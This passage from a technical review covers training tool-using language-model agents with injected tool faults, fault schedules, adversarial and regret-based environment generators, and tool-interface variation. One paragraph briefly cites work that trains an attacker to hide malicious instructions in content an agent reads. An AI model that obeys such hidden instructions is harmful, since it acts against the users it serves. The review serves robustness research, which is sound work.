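| Failure with working tools | −1.00 | −1.73 |
| Recovery from a fault | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Failure after a fault | −1.00 | −0.58 |

Scoring clean and faulty attempts separately gives a recovery from a fault three times as much weight as an ordinary success. It also penalizes a failure with working tools, which the agent could probably have avoided, much more than a failure after a fault. When the attempts are scored together, all successes count the same, as do all failures, and each score depends partly on whether the agent got broken tools.

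Recovering earns 2.0 points more advantage than failing with joint scoring and 2.3 more with separate scoring, so the preference for recovery is almost equally strong. Joint scoring mainly lowers the advantages of faulty attempts and raises those of clean ones. Because the agent's choices do not determine which attempts get faults, these shifts tend to cancel over many groups. In a small group they can still distort training, especially if all the faulty attempts end the same way, as with the sensible handovers in Bench2Robust's impossible episodes.

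Chen and colleagues score clean and noisy attempts separately so that neither group dominates the training. Dong and colleagues prefer to keep real failures in the mixture "without letting them form a contrast of their own", so they do not compare the faulty attempts as a separate group.

The number of attempts may matter more than either argument. Agent-Reflex has only two faulty attempts per task. If these were scored separately, they would get +1 and −1 when one succeeded and the other failed, and both would get zero otherwise, which is a very crude signal. NoisyAgent makes 32 or 64 attempts per task (the paper gives both figures), and up to 16 or 32 of them can be noisy, so separate averages are much more reliable.

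Neither team compared the two scoring methods with everything else held constant. Dong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with their own version of NoisyAgent's reinforcement learning, on the same tasks and for the same 100 steps as Agent-Reflex's final stage, which did better. But the two training methods also differ in their noise schedules and token-level guidance, so the result does not show which scoring method is better.

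### When no faulty attempt succeeds

Suppose the clean attempts again earn 1, 1, 1 and 0, but all four faulty attempts fail. With separate scoring, the faulty attempts form a group with identical rewards, so the model learns only from the clean ones. The computing time spent on the faulty attempts is wasted, and the model will probably fail in the same way next time.

Joint scoring does produce a signal in this case. The mean of the eight rewards is 0.375, so each success has an advantage of +1.29 and each failure −0.77. But none of the four attempts with broken tools recovered, so the signal discourages everything the agent did in them. If one of these attempts tried a good substitute tool and then failed because of a typing error in an address, joint scoring discourages the good choice as much as the typing error.

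More attempts make a success more likely. If an agent recovers with probability p, the chance of at least one recovery in n faulty attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that recovers 5% of the time has about a 10% chance of recovering at least once in two faulty attempts, 34% in eight and 81% in 32. NoisyAgent's large groups are therefore well suited to rare recoveries, but they need many more episodes.

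Using hints takes less compute. Chen and colleagues put Bench2Robust's recovery advice in the prompt during training for this reason. The advice makes the agent more likely to retry, switch tools or check a result, and training can then reinforce the attempts in which this works. If a hint raised the recovery rate from 5% to 20%, the chance of at least one success in eight faulty attempts would rise from 34% to 83%.

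A model that always practises with advice may come to depend on it. On tasks with faults and the original tools, removing the advice at test time lowered the score of Bench2Robust's trained 4-billion-parameter model by 14.4 points, but that of the 8-billion-parameter model by only 4.0. Part of each drop comes from losing useful advice, which also helped untrained models.

Agent-Reflex avoids this mismatch by deleting the rules from the examples before the model learns from them, and by leaving the rules out of the attempts during reinforcement learning. The drawback is that in this final stage the model has to find new recoveries without the rules, using what it learned from imitation, in only two faulty attempts per task.

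## How are the rate and severity of faults scheduled?

An attempt with the injector switched on may still contain no fault. If each tool call has an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of at least one fault in n calls is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64% for an episode of 20 calls. The other 36% of episodes are clean by luck. Papers usually give the rate per call, but the rate per episode determines how often an agent has to deal with a fault at all, and it depends heavily on the length of the task:

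| Fault rate per call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 20 calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 40% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The number of fault-free attempts depends on the share of attempts exposed to faults as well as the rate per call. Bench2Robust applies a rate of 40% per call to only half of the attempts at each task, so just over half of all nine-call attempts are free of random faults. Applying a lower rate of 10% per call to every attempt would leave only 39% of nine-call attempts fault-free.

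### An experiment with different failure rates

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how the rate of tool failures during training affects performance in tests with working tools. It used TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency where an agent looks up flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions and then writes an itinerary. An itinerary succeeds only if it breaks no commonsense rule and meets all the user's constraints, such as a budget. During training, each tool call had a fixed chance, from 0% to 10%, of returning a message that the tool was not available.

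With no injected failures, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the same reward solved 48.2% of the 1,000 test tasks. The success rate changed only slightly at failure rates up to 5%. At 10%, it fell clearly, and training was slower and less stable.

Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to a shortage of successful attempts, and rough arithmetic makes this plausible. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 12.2% of the test tasks. If each attempt took nine calls and any failed call ruined it, the model would solve 7.7% of tasks at a 5% failure rate and 4.7% at 10%. The chance of at least one success in a group of eight attempts would fall from 65% without failures to 47% and 32% at those failure rates. The real loss must be smaller, because the agent can retry and the reward gives partial credit.

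The wording of the error may have made matters worse. The message describes the tool as "not available", but even at the highest fault rate a retry would work nine times out of ten. The system prompt also requires the agent to treat all tool output as authoritative. An agent that acted on the message would stop searching for hotels and could not complete the plan. A timeout message at the same rate might do less damage, so 5% is not a general limit.

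Because the tests contained no failures, the experiment measures how much training with faults harms clean performance, but not how much it helps when faults occur. In Bench2Robust, 40% of calls were faulty in half of the training attempts and the other half were guaranteed to be clean. Clean performance stayed at about 64%. The guaranteed clean attempts are a likely reason that this model's performance held while the other's fell, but the tasks, errors and prompts differ too much to be sure.

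### Raising the noise as the agent improves

A developer who does not know the right rate in advance can start low and raise it during training. OpenAI used a version of this idea, called automatic domain randomization, in its 2019 work on a robot hand that manipulates a Rubik's Cube. Training begins with fixed values for properties of the simulation, such as the size of the cube. The algorithm then gives each property a range. From time to time it sets one property to the edge of its range and measures how well the hand performs. It widens the range if performance is above an upper threshold and narrows it if performance is below a lower one. The same method applied to tool faults might train the agent on fault rates between 0% and 5%, test it at 5%, and extend the range to 6% once it does well enough.

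NoisyAgent's scheduler instead tracks the robustness gap, Δ, during training. Chen and colleagues start without noise. When Δ for one type of noise falls below 0.05, or five percentage points, the scheduler makes that type more severe and applies it to more attempts, up to half of the total. Greater severity means more frequent faults for tools and stranger behaviour for simulated users. The published rule only increases perturbations, whereas OpenAI's algorithm can also reduce them.

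The gap is a flawed measure of readiness because it is also small when the agent fails at everything. On food-delivery tasks, the untrained Qwen3-8B has a gap of only two points, so the rule would add more noise even though the model fails about seven tasks in eight. OpenAI's threshold on performance itself avoids this problem. A scheduler for tool faults could require both a small gap and a reasonable success rate.

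The gap is also hard to measure precisely. The smaller of the two batch sizes in the paper allows at most 256 clean and 256 noisy attempts per training step. At a success rate of around 30%, the standard error of the gap Δ is about four points, nearly as large as the threshold. A scheduler that acted on single steps would often raise the noise by chance, so it needs to average Δ over several steps.

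In Chen and colleagues' experiment on delivery tasks, the schedule raised the noisy score only from 20.00 to 21.50. That is six more successes in 400 attempts, which could easily be chance. Training with noise of fixed difficulty accounted for four of the 5.5 points that the full method gained over training without noise. It is also unclear from the description of this test whether the share of noisy attempts still grew in the fixed version.

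### The same idea in a large model

Meituan used a curriculum of this kind to train LongCat. Its engineers measured the gap between perfect and imperfect environments and made the noise harder and more varied as the model learned to handle it. The table shows the model's scores before reinforcement learning alongside the results with and without noise. All scores are success rates in percent.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
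| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-bench, clean | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-bench, noisy | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |
| Robustness gap, in points | 20.0 | 24.9 | 21.1 |
| VitaBench, clean | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench, noisy | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |
| Robustness gap, in points | 3.7 | 15.3 | 8.8 |

Training without noise widened the gap between clean and noisy scores on both benchmarks, because the model improved more on clean tasks. Adding noise to the training closed much of this gap. On VitaBench, the model trained with noise kept 70% of its clean score in a noisy environment, while the model trained without noise kept 47%.

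These results are good evidence that noise training can work on a large model. They provide little evidence about the schedule, because they compare scheduled noise with no noise. They are also not independent of NoisyAgent. Several of NoisyAgent's authors work at Meituan, and the two papers describe the curriculum in nearly the same words. Much of the NoisyAgent team also helped write AgentNoiseBench, the benchmark used for NoisyAgent's noisy tests.

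### Five phases with entry conditions

Bench2Robust keeps the random fault rate at 40% per call throughout and schedules the kind of recovery that the agent has to learn. Chen and colleagues divide training into five phases:

| Phase | Random faults allowed per episode | Retry works / switch needed / nothing works | Condition for moving on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 100% / 0% / 0% | Average reward above 0.25 for three iterations |
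| 2 | 2 | 80% / 20% / 0% | Agent switches tools in over 25% of cases and succeeds in over 25% |
| 3 | 5 | 60% / 40% / 0% | Same as phase 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 40% / 50% / 10% | Agent hands over in more than half of impossible episodes, takes under 15 turns and gets no worse at solvable ones |
| 5 | 5 | 30% / 45% / 25% | Training stops early if the agent keeps handing over too often |

This order makes sense because an agent that has never retried successfully gains little from an episode in which retrying is useless, and one that meets impossible tasks too early may learn to give up. The conditions also refer to particular skills, whereas NoisyAgent's gap could close without the agent learning to switch tools.

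Some of the conditions may be too easy to meet. The untrained model completes about 64% of clean tasks. If the average reward in phase 1 includes the clean half of the attempts, it would exceed 0.25 almost immediately, however the model responded to faults. The handover condition in phase 4 is based on how often the agent stops, which Chen and colleagues describe as a diagnostic, not a measure of correct judgement.

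Limiting the number of faults also changes when in the episode they occur. At 40% per call, the injector reaches a limit of two faults after about five calls on average, and after that every tool that is not blocked works perfectly. A customer-service agent typically looks things up first and changes records later, so in the first two phases it mostly practises handling failed lookups. A lower rate per call would spread the same number of faults over the whole episode.

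The limit on consecutive faults also matters. When Chen and colleagues tested their trained model with advice, it solved 52.2% of tasks if the same tool could not fail twice in a row, 43.8% if it could fail up to twice in a row, and 41.8% if it could fail up to three times. The total number of faults allowed also rose, from three to five to seven. The untrained model solved 22% to 24% of tasks throughout. Much of the trained model's advantage therefore seems to depend on a retry working soon, so the length of a fault is at least as important to schedule as its frequency.

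### Starting with unusually helpful errors

*Don't Just Fine-tune the Agent, Tune the Environment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies difficulty without injecting faults. Its method, *Environment Tuning*, starts with messages that make the agent's own errors easier to understand, and later restores the ordinary messages.

An agent that tries to book a flight with a wrong airport code normally sees "No available route", which doesn't reveal the mistake. The modified environment returns an error saying that the airport code is invalid, so the agent can work out that it should look up the code first. An agent that gives a full path to a delete command normally gets a "file not found" error, even if the file exists. In the modified environment, the error says that the command accepts only file names.

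Training has four stages. The agent first learns to write valid tool calls, then practises basic tasks with the helpful messages. In the third stage, it also gets tasks with missing information, missing tools and long, distracting context. The fourth stage keeps these tasks but removes the helpful messages. Lu and colleagues move to the next stage only when accuracy on separate validation tasks has stopped rising and the size of the training updates is stable. Their rule depends on whether the agent has learned what it can from the current stage, whereas NoisyAgent's depends on how well the agent copes with noise.

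The method used 400 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use. When Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same number of tasks in a single stage, the model improved by only 10% before training collapsed within 70 steps. This is stronger evidence for staging than NoisyAgent's 1.5 points, but the model started near zero and had to learn the format of tool calls as well as the tasks. The full method also changes the rewards and the error messages, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the order of the stages.

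The same approach could apply to injected faults. Early in training, an outage might produce the message "Service busy, try again in two seconds", and later only the code 503. The fault rate would stay the same, but the agent would increasingly have to work out the remedy itself.

### Would a fixed mixture do as well?

A fixed mixture of mild and severe faults already behaves somewhat like a curriculum, because a group of attempts teaches the model something only if the results differ. Suppose an agent recovers from a mild fault 50% of the time early in training and 95% later, and from a severe fault 2% of the time early and 50% later. For eight faulty attempts scored separately from the clean ones, the chance that the results differ is:

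| Fault | Early in training | Later in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | 99% | 34% |
| Severe | 15% | 99% |

When an agent trains on a fixed mixture of faults, the useful practice shifts from mild faults to severe ones even without a scheduler. A schedule saves the computing time that a fixed mixture uses on severe faults early in training and on mild faults late in training. A schedule matters more if the agent never recovers from the severe faults, because more training on the same mixture does not help unless practice on mild faults improves its handling of severe ones.

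Results on task difficulty support the same conclusion. Wu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a constant mixture of easy, medium and hard travel tasks, and it solved 49.9% of the test tasks. It solved 45.3% when trained on only easy tasks and 25.9% when trained on only hard ones. They also tried a reward that became stricter in stages. This reward gave the best results for their two smaller models, by less than two points, but the 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.0% with it and 62.8% with the best constant reward. Stronger models may need less staging, although neither experiment involved faults.

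The evidence favours including clean attempts and some variety in difficulty, but it does not establish that fault rates need a schedule. Agent-Reflex kept a quarter of its attempts faulty throughout reinforcement learning and still improved on noisy tests, although earlier imitation training had already taught it to recover. Without better evidence, a constant mixture is a sensible starting point because it has fewer settings to get wrong.

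A fair test of gradually increasing noise would use the same total amount of noise in both schedules. If the share of noisy attempts rises steadily from zero to 50%, it averages 25%, so a comparison with a constant 50% could not separate the benefit of gradual change from the benefit of less noise. A constant 25% would be a better baseline. Each schedule would also need several training runs, because the differences so far are small enough to be due to chance.

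The fault level at which a schedule ends should be tested separately. Environment Tuning finishes under the conditions of the final test, but NoisyAgent and Bench2Robust finish at or near their harshest settings. An agent that has just trained with frequent faults may check and retry more than reliable tools require. Even so, Bench2Robust's trained model with advice beat the untrained model by 12.4 points when faults were rarer, at a rate of 10% per call. A short final period of training at a realistic fault rate might still remove some unnecessary caution, and nothing new would have to be built for it.

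## Can a generator find the faults worth training on?

A schedule controls how often and how severely an injector uses the faults on a list, but someone has to write that list. Kaynar and colleagues wrote nine types of fault for their test environment, and even a list that short covers many situations. If any of nine faults can hit any of 16 tools on any of the tool's first ten calls, there are 1,440 single faults and about a million pairs. Most of these are poor training material, because the agent can already handle them or no agent could.

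A generator is a program that searches the space of possible faults for useful ones and keeps searching as the agent improves. Lineage-driven fault injection also searches for combinations of faults, but it looks for any that break a fixed system. A training generator has to find failures that the agent can learn to avoid.

### Training against an opponent

The idea of a learned opponent comes from robotics. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots to walk, hop, swim or balance a pole while a second policy, the adversary, pushed them off course. The adversary's reward is the robot's reward with the sign reversed, which makes the game zero-sum. If μ is the robot's policy, ν the adversary's and R the robot's total reward, the robot seeks the policy that achieves

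max over μ of (min over ν of R(μ, ν))

This is the minimax return, the highest reward the robot can guarantee against the worst disturbance. The two policies take turns learning, each practising against a frozen copy of the other. A permanently frozen adversary would be a mistake because the robot could adapt to its particular habits.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with an adversary and 50 without. On average, the robots trained with an adversary did better on four of the five tasks, even when nothing pushed them during testing. The fifth task, balancing a pole, was easy with either method. The advantage was smaller for the best single policies. The adversary raised the best score from 5,093 to 5,444 for one running robot and from 5,418 to 5,854 for the walker, but slightly lowered it for the hopper and swimmer. Robots trained with an adversary also coped better when the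 researchers changed their mass or the friction of the floor, although the adversary had only applied forces. This is encouraging for training on tool faults, since deployed agents will meet problems that no injector produced.

The method needs a limit on the adversary's strength, because a strong enough adversary can always prevent the agent from completing the task. An adversary that controls software tools can easily do this by disabling all of them. Training two policies against each other is also hard to stabilize. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites work in which the method had trouble converging even on simple linear systems. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) proposes a remedy that rewards both policies for keeping their actions varied.

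### Regret and avoidable failures

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the adversary should instead maximize regret, which is the best score any policy could achieve in the environment minus the agent's score. In unsupervised environment design, a developer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and an algorithm chooses their values to suit the agent's current ability. For a fault injector, the parameters would be which tool fails, when and how.

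Suppose a generator can choose between three faults:

| Fault | Agent's score | Best possible score | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All tools dead | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One field renamed | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| One timeout | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

An adversary that minimizes the agent's score chooses faults that make the task impossible, such as dead tools. Every attempt then scores 0, and GRPO produces no learning signal because it relies on score differences between attempts at the same task. A generator that maximizes regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's score, chooses faults that leave the agent the most room to improve, such as a renamed field.

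The best possible score is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent, the antagonist. Their algorithm, PAIRED, trains three policies together. The adversary builds an environment, which the antagonist and the main agent both attempt. The adversary and the antagonist each receive a reward equal to the antagonist's score minus the main agent's. An impossible environment gives them no reward, because both agents fail. If faster solutions score higher, the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest environment that only the antagonist can solve. Once the main agent learns to solve that environment, the adversary has to find a harder one, which creates a curriculum without a schedule.

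Dennis and colleagues prove that if all three policies reach an equilibrium, the main agent minimizes its worst-case regret. Training may never reach that equilibrium, but agents trained with PAIRED still did best in two test mazes. In a hand-designed labyrinth they had not seen, they reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a pure adversary and 0% for those trained on random mazes. In a harder maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two groups in none. Each figure comes from only 50 trials over five training runs, but random training clearly failed on both mazes. In a test with a hopping robot, removing the limit on a pure adversary's force drove the robot's reward to zero, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible.

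### Why regret is hard to estimate

The accuracy of PAIRED's regret estimate depends on how well its antagonist performs. If the antagonist is a second copy of the same language model and also handles the renamed field 20% of the time, the estimated regret is about zero and the generator moves on to other faults, although the true regret is 0.70.

The estimate can also be too high. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues compare the antagonist's best attempt with the main agent's average. Suppose both agents succeed half the time and make four attempts each. The antagonist succeeds at least once in 94% of cases, so the average estimate is about 0.44 even though neither agent is better. The formula therefore partly measures how inconsistent the agents are.

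Substituting the agent's clean score for the best possible score brings back the original problem, because dead tools would then show a gap of 0.90, the largest in the table. In tool environments, the injector records what it broke. A scripted solver with access to those records could attempt the task, and its score would be a lower bound on the best possible score. For a renamed field, the script would read the new name from the records.

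Other methods avoid a second agent by using a value function, a network that predicts how much reward the agent will earn. One common estimate of regret is the highest return so far in an environment minus the predicted return. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman et al., 2024) tested such estimates on 2,500 simulated navigation maps, spread evenly from those the robot always failed to those it always solved. The estimates were poor at identifying maps the robot solved only sometimes, so it spent much of its training on maps it had already mastered. The researchers suspect that the value function predicts badly when the robot sees only part of its surroundings. Exact regret worked well where they could compute it.

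They propose a simpler measure called learnability:

learnability = p × (1 − p)

Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in one environment. The first factor is the chance of a success to learn from, and the second is the room for improvement. The product is zero if the agent always fails or always succeeds, and it peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. The method tries 5,000 random environments, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and trains half on those and half on new random ones. It beat random selection and the regret-based methods it was compared with on four sets of navigation and grid-world tasks.

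Regret and learnability can disagree sharply about tool faults, as two further invented cases show:

| Fault | Agent's score | Best possible score | Regret | Learnability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One field renamed | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| One timeout | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Data in an unfamiliar format | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Lost reply, no way to check | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

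A generator that selects faults by regret favours the unfamiliar format, where the agent has no successes to learn from. If it selects by learnability instead, it favours the lost reply. There the agent can only guess whether its payment went through, so the agent succeeds half the time by luck and practice will not help. A generator that uses learnability therefore still needs a separate check that skill can change the outcome.

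Learnability has a practical advantage for language-model agents trained with GRPO. GRPO already makes several attempts at each task, so it gives a rough success rate for every fault in the current training batch without extra attempts. This matters because trying out 5,000 environments takes little compute in a fast robot simulator but a lot when each attempt needs many calls to a language model.

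### Replaying useful faults

A developer can apply these measures to an existing list before building anything that invents faults. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, give each video-game level a score after the agent plays it, based on how far the value function's predictions were from the results. The algorithm then either picks a new level or replays an old one, with probability

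P = (1 − ρ) × P_score + ρ × P_staleness

P_score favours levels with high scores. P_staleness favours levels that the agent has not played for a long time, because their scores were computed with an older version of the agent. The constant ρ sets the balance between the two. Choosing levels this way improved results on unseen levels in 10 of 16 games, compared with choosing them at random.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) combines replay, which adapts quickly but creates no new levels, with PAIRED, which creates new levels but adapts slowly.

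For tool faults, the "level" would be the task plus a record such as "the order lookup renames the status field on its first call". GRPO has no value function, so the score would have to be computed without one, and learnability is the obvious choice.

### Language models that design environments

A language model can write new tasks, which older generators that placed walls and obstacles could not. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, start with two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One is the agent, and the other is a simulator that writes tasks for it, including the tool descriptions and a way to check the answer. The simulator's reward depends on the agent's success rate p̂ over a batch of related tasks:

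R = exp(−β(p̂ − α)²)

The target success rate α is 0.5, and β determines how quickly the reward falls as the success rate moves away from the target. The simulator then trains on its own tasks, with more weight on those that earned a higher reward. Batches with a success rate more than 0.1 from the target do not count. Within that range, the reward barely varies unless β is large (at β = 10 it runs from 0.90 to 1), so the selection probably depends mostly on this cut-off.

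Guo and colleagues justify the target by proving that the learning signal is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. Their proof covers a simpler algorithm than the GRPO they use. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes the average squared advantage the same in every group with mixed results. The signal then depends on how often groups have mixed results, and with eight attempts per group, 83% still do at a success rate of 0.2. A fault generator could therefore accept faults with a wide range of difficulty.

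The agent's success rate on the simulator's tasks started at 14% and then stayed mostly between 40% and 60%, while the required answers grew 49% longer. The table compares the percentage scores of the trained agent and the original model on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Original model | Trained with GenEnv |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 14.2 | 54.5 |
| Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard | 7.0 | 41.8 |
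| API-Bank (tool use) | 61.6 | 79.1 |
| Bamboogle (multi-step questions) | 68.0 | 76.0 |
| TravelPlanner | 14.3 | 16.6 |

These gains include the benefit of ordinary training, so they don't show how much the adaptive simulator helped. Two other comparisons are more informative. GenEnv did 12.3% better than a version whose simulator wrote new tasks throughout but never learned from the agent's results. It also scored 0.458 on validation tasks, while an agent trained on 3.3 times as much synthetic data, which the stronger model Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance, scored 0.438. Adapting the tasks seems to help, but by much less than the gains in the table.

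*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses a zero-sum game instead. GPT-5.2 writes both the environments and the policies as Python programs, for mazes, two-dimensional navigation and simulated driving. In each round, it proposes several variants of the latest environment and keeps the one on which the current policies do worst. It then writes a new policy for that environment.

A new policy may perform worse in old environments than earlier policies did, so COvolve keeps every policy and chooses among them at random. It sets the probabilities to maximize the lowest success rate across all the environments so far. Suppose an older policy succeeds 90% of the time in the old environment and 10% in the new one, while a newer policy succeeds 30% and 80% of the time. Using the older policy in 38% of episodes and the newer one in the rest gives a success rate of about 53% in both environments.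 The lowest success rate would be 10% with the older policy alone and 30% with the newer one alone.

The mixture retained skills that the latest policy had lost, but both scored 100% on three unseen mazes. In an unseen town, the mixture completed 71% of drives and the latest policy 62%. These averages come from two runs, and the mazes were easier than the ones in training. Storing many policies takes little space when they are short programs but a lot when they are large language models, so a language-model developer would more likely keep training on old faults alongside new ones.

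### Generators for tool faults

A brief search found no generator that learns which tool faults to inject. Kaynar and colleagues inject faults from a fixed list, as do Mazumder and Lia. NoisyAgent uses a language model to write faulty replies, but that model does not learn which replies are useful for training.

The most closely related methods generate attacks. In *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), a model that constructs harmful situations trains alongside an agent that has to complete its tasks safely. The method gives more weight to tasks on which the agent's reward varies more, much as a learnability score would. This worked better than training against a fixed attacker. *CoER* (2026) trains an attacker that hides malicious instructions in the content the agent reads. Both papers show that this kind of joint training is feasible with tool-using agents. However, an attacker may legitimately look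 for the most damaging input, whereas a useful tool fault should resemble an ordinary breakdown.

*SEAL* (2026) makes the descriptions and error messages in a tool environment more helpful where the agent keeps failing. A fault generator could do the opposite, using the same record of failures to decide what to break.

### How a generator can go wrong

Impossible faults are the best-understood problem. A regret objective discourages them in theory, but most working systems rely on direct checks. COvolve's designer must use helper functions that ensure each environment has a solution. *SIMWORLD STUDIO* (2026), in which a coding agent builds three-dimensional worlds for navigation, confirms that a walkable path connects the start to the goal. The equivalent for tool faults is to confirm that the agent can still get the information it needs.

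Implausible faults are harder to exclude, because neither regret nor learnability measures realism. A generator might learn to break a tool just before the agent's last step in every episode, which real servers do not do. Guo and colleagues penalize the simulator for drifting too far from its original behaviour, but that helps only if the original was realistic. *SIMWORLD STUDIO* combines physical checks with a vision model that judges the scene. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that methods for checking correctness are well established but that diversity, complexity and fidelity have been studied too little. For tool faults, the simplest safeguard is to restrict the generator to error messages and delays that appear in real logs.

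A generator can also lose variety by repeating one successful fault. Jiang and colleagues warn that replay can narrow to a few levels if their scores do not fall with repetition. The staleness term works against this, as does the random half of Rutherford and colleagues' training set. *CoER* first trains its attacker on a varied set of successful attacks, so that it has more than one strategy to develop.

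When a language model simulates the tools as well as choosing the faults, it may contradict itself by accident, for example by reporting an order as delivered and two calls later as pending. The agent then cannot distinguish these errors from injected ones, and the verifier may mark a correct answer as wrong. GenEnv's reward could even favour such errors. If half of the simulator's answer keys were wrong, a perfect agent would succeed half the time and the simulator would receive the maximum reward. GenEnv keeps only attempts that it can run and score, but this filter would not catch a wrong key. Using an ordinary database with a fixed verifier avoids most of these problems, because the generator then chooses only which tool reply to corrupt and how.

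The generator tailors its faults to one model at one stage of training. A fault that one agent overcomes half the time may be trivial for a stronger agent and impossible for a weaker one, so a saved set of faults goes out of date and must be rescored for each model. Such a set is also a poor basis for comparison. Sygkounas and colleagues do not average their main results over separate runs because each run produced different environments.

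A developer who builds a fault generator should compare it with random draws from the same space of faults, using the same total compute, because random selection can be hard to beat. When Rutherford and colleagues tested the leading regret-based methods on navigation with several robots, none did better than choosing maps at random.

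## What does varying interfaces and observations during training achieve?

An agent can fail when its interface changes, even if every tool works. A company may rename its order lookup tool, a website may redesign its checkout page, or a developer may move the agent to a different harness, the software that formats prompts and runs the agent's tool calls. Developers vary these things during training so that the agent reads the current interface instead of recalling the one it was trained on.

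The same change can be harmless or a fault, depending on what the agent can see. If a server renames an argument, the change is harmless when the tool's description lists the new name, because the agent only has to read it, but it is a fault when the description still lists the old name.

### One tool in three forms

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, rewrote the tools of 12 simulated domains, such as home heating and car navigation, in up to 32 equivalent forms. Here are three forms of their thermostat tool:

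| Form | What the agent reads | Call that heats the upstairs to 21 degrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | A tool named `set_thermostat`, with a description and the arguments zone, mode and temperature | `set_thermostat(zone="upstairs", mode="heat", temperature=21)` |
| Opaque name | A tool named `fn_1748c5`, with the same description and arguments | `fn_1748c5(zone="upstairs", mode="heat", temperature=21)` |
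| Merged | One tool named `execute` for all heating functions, with a list of operations and optional arguments for each | `execute(operation="set_thermostat", set_thermostat::zone="upstairs", ...)` |

All three calls must trigger the same action with the same values and leave the house in the same state. The description must also contain everything the agent needs to write a valid call, including exact argument names and permitted values. Liu, Tan and colleagues test this by translating a known correct solution into each new form, running it and comparing the resulting actions with the originals. About 50,000 such checks exposed three errors in their rewriting code.

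*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, shows how easily such errors occur. The models' developers trained with nine combinations of formats, with tool definitions in JSON, XML or Markdown and calls in JSON, XML or a typed version of XML. They found it hard to ensure that every format gave the model all the information it needed. The model sometimes supplied an argument called "date_of_birth" when the tool required "dob", which led to errors and retries. Fixing the bug raised accuracy in one test from 74.65% to 76.98%.

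### Rewritten tools

Most superficial changes do little harm. When Liu, Tan and colleagues removed the descriptions, reordered the arguments or nested them inside another object, the success rates of nine open models on 2,748 tasks changed by at most four points. Opaque names lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B from 54% to 27%, but they lowered the 14-billion-parameter version's score by only three points and didn't lower the 32-billion-parameter version's at all. Names and descriptions give largely the same information, so most models can manage with either.

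Changing how the agent must call tools is much more damaging. Merging all of a domain's functions into one tool lowered success by a median of 19 points. Often the model chose the right function but called it directly by name instead of through the merged tool. If the environment had accepted those calls, Qwen3-4B would have scored 38 points higher.

Liu, Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, either on the original tools alone or on seven forms in rotation. Both versions used the same 2,000 requests. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs for the trained models:

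| Form of the tools | Untrained | Trained on the original form | Trained on seven forms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 77 | 82 | 81 |
| Arguments reordered | 78 | 84 | 82 |
| All functions of a domain merged | 36 | 47 | 79 |
| One action spread over several calls | 28 | 30 | 62 |
| Arguments hidden until the agent asks for them | 7 | 13 | 75 |

Reinforcement learning on several forms of the tools greatly improved scores on the difficult forms and barely lowered the score on the original. Supervised fine-tuning on the same mixture also improved scores on the difficult forms, but it lowered the score on the original tools by eight points. The gains from reinforcement learning depended on removing the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting behaviour. Bench2Robust's training collapsed without that penalty, so the right setting probably varies between environments.

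The model did not learn to read interfaces in general. In a further experiment with supervised fine-tuning, the gains carried over to new combinations of familiar changes and to closely related ones, but not to new kinds of change. On four existing benchmarks with rewritten tools, reinforcement learning on the mixture added three points on average for the forms covered in training and 0.3 points for the others.

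*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found broader transfer, although in a narrower setting. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B by imitation on map searches and calculations, then tested it on tasks where a tool kept its familiar name but had a new description that forbade its use. After ordinary training, this change lowered accuracy by 50.4 points compared with unaltered tasks. When some training examples had reworded tool names and documentation, accuracy fell by only 14.9 points.

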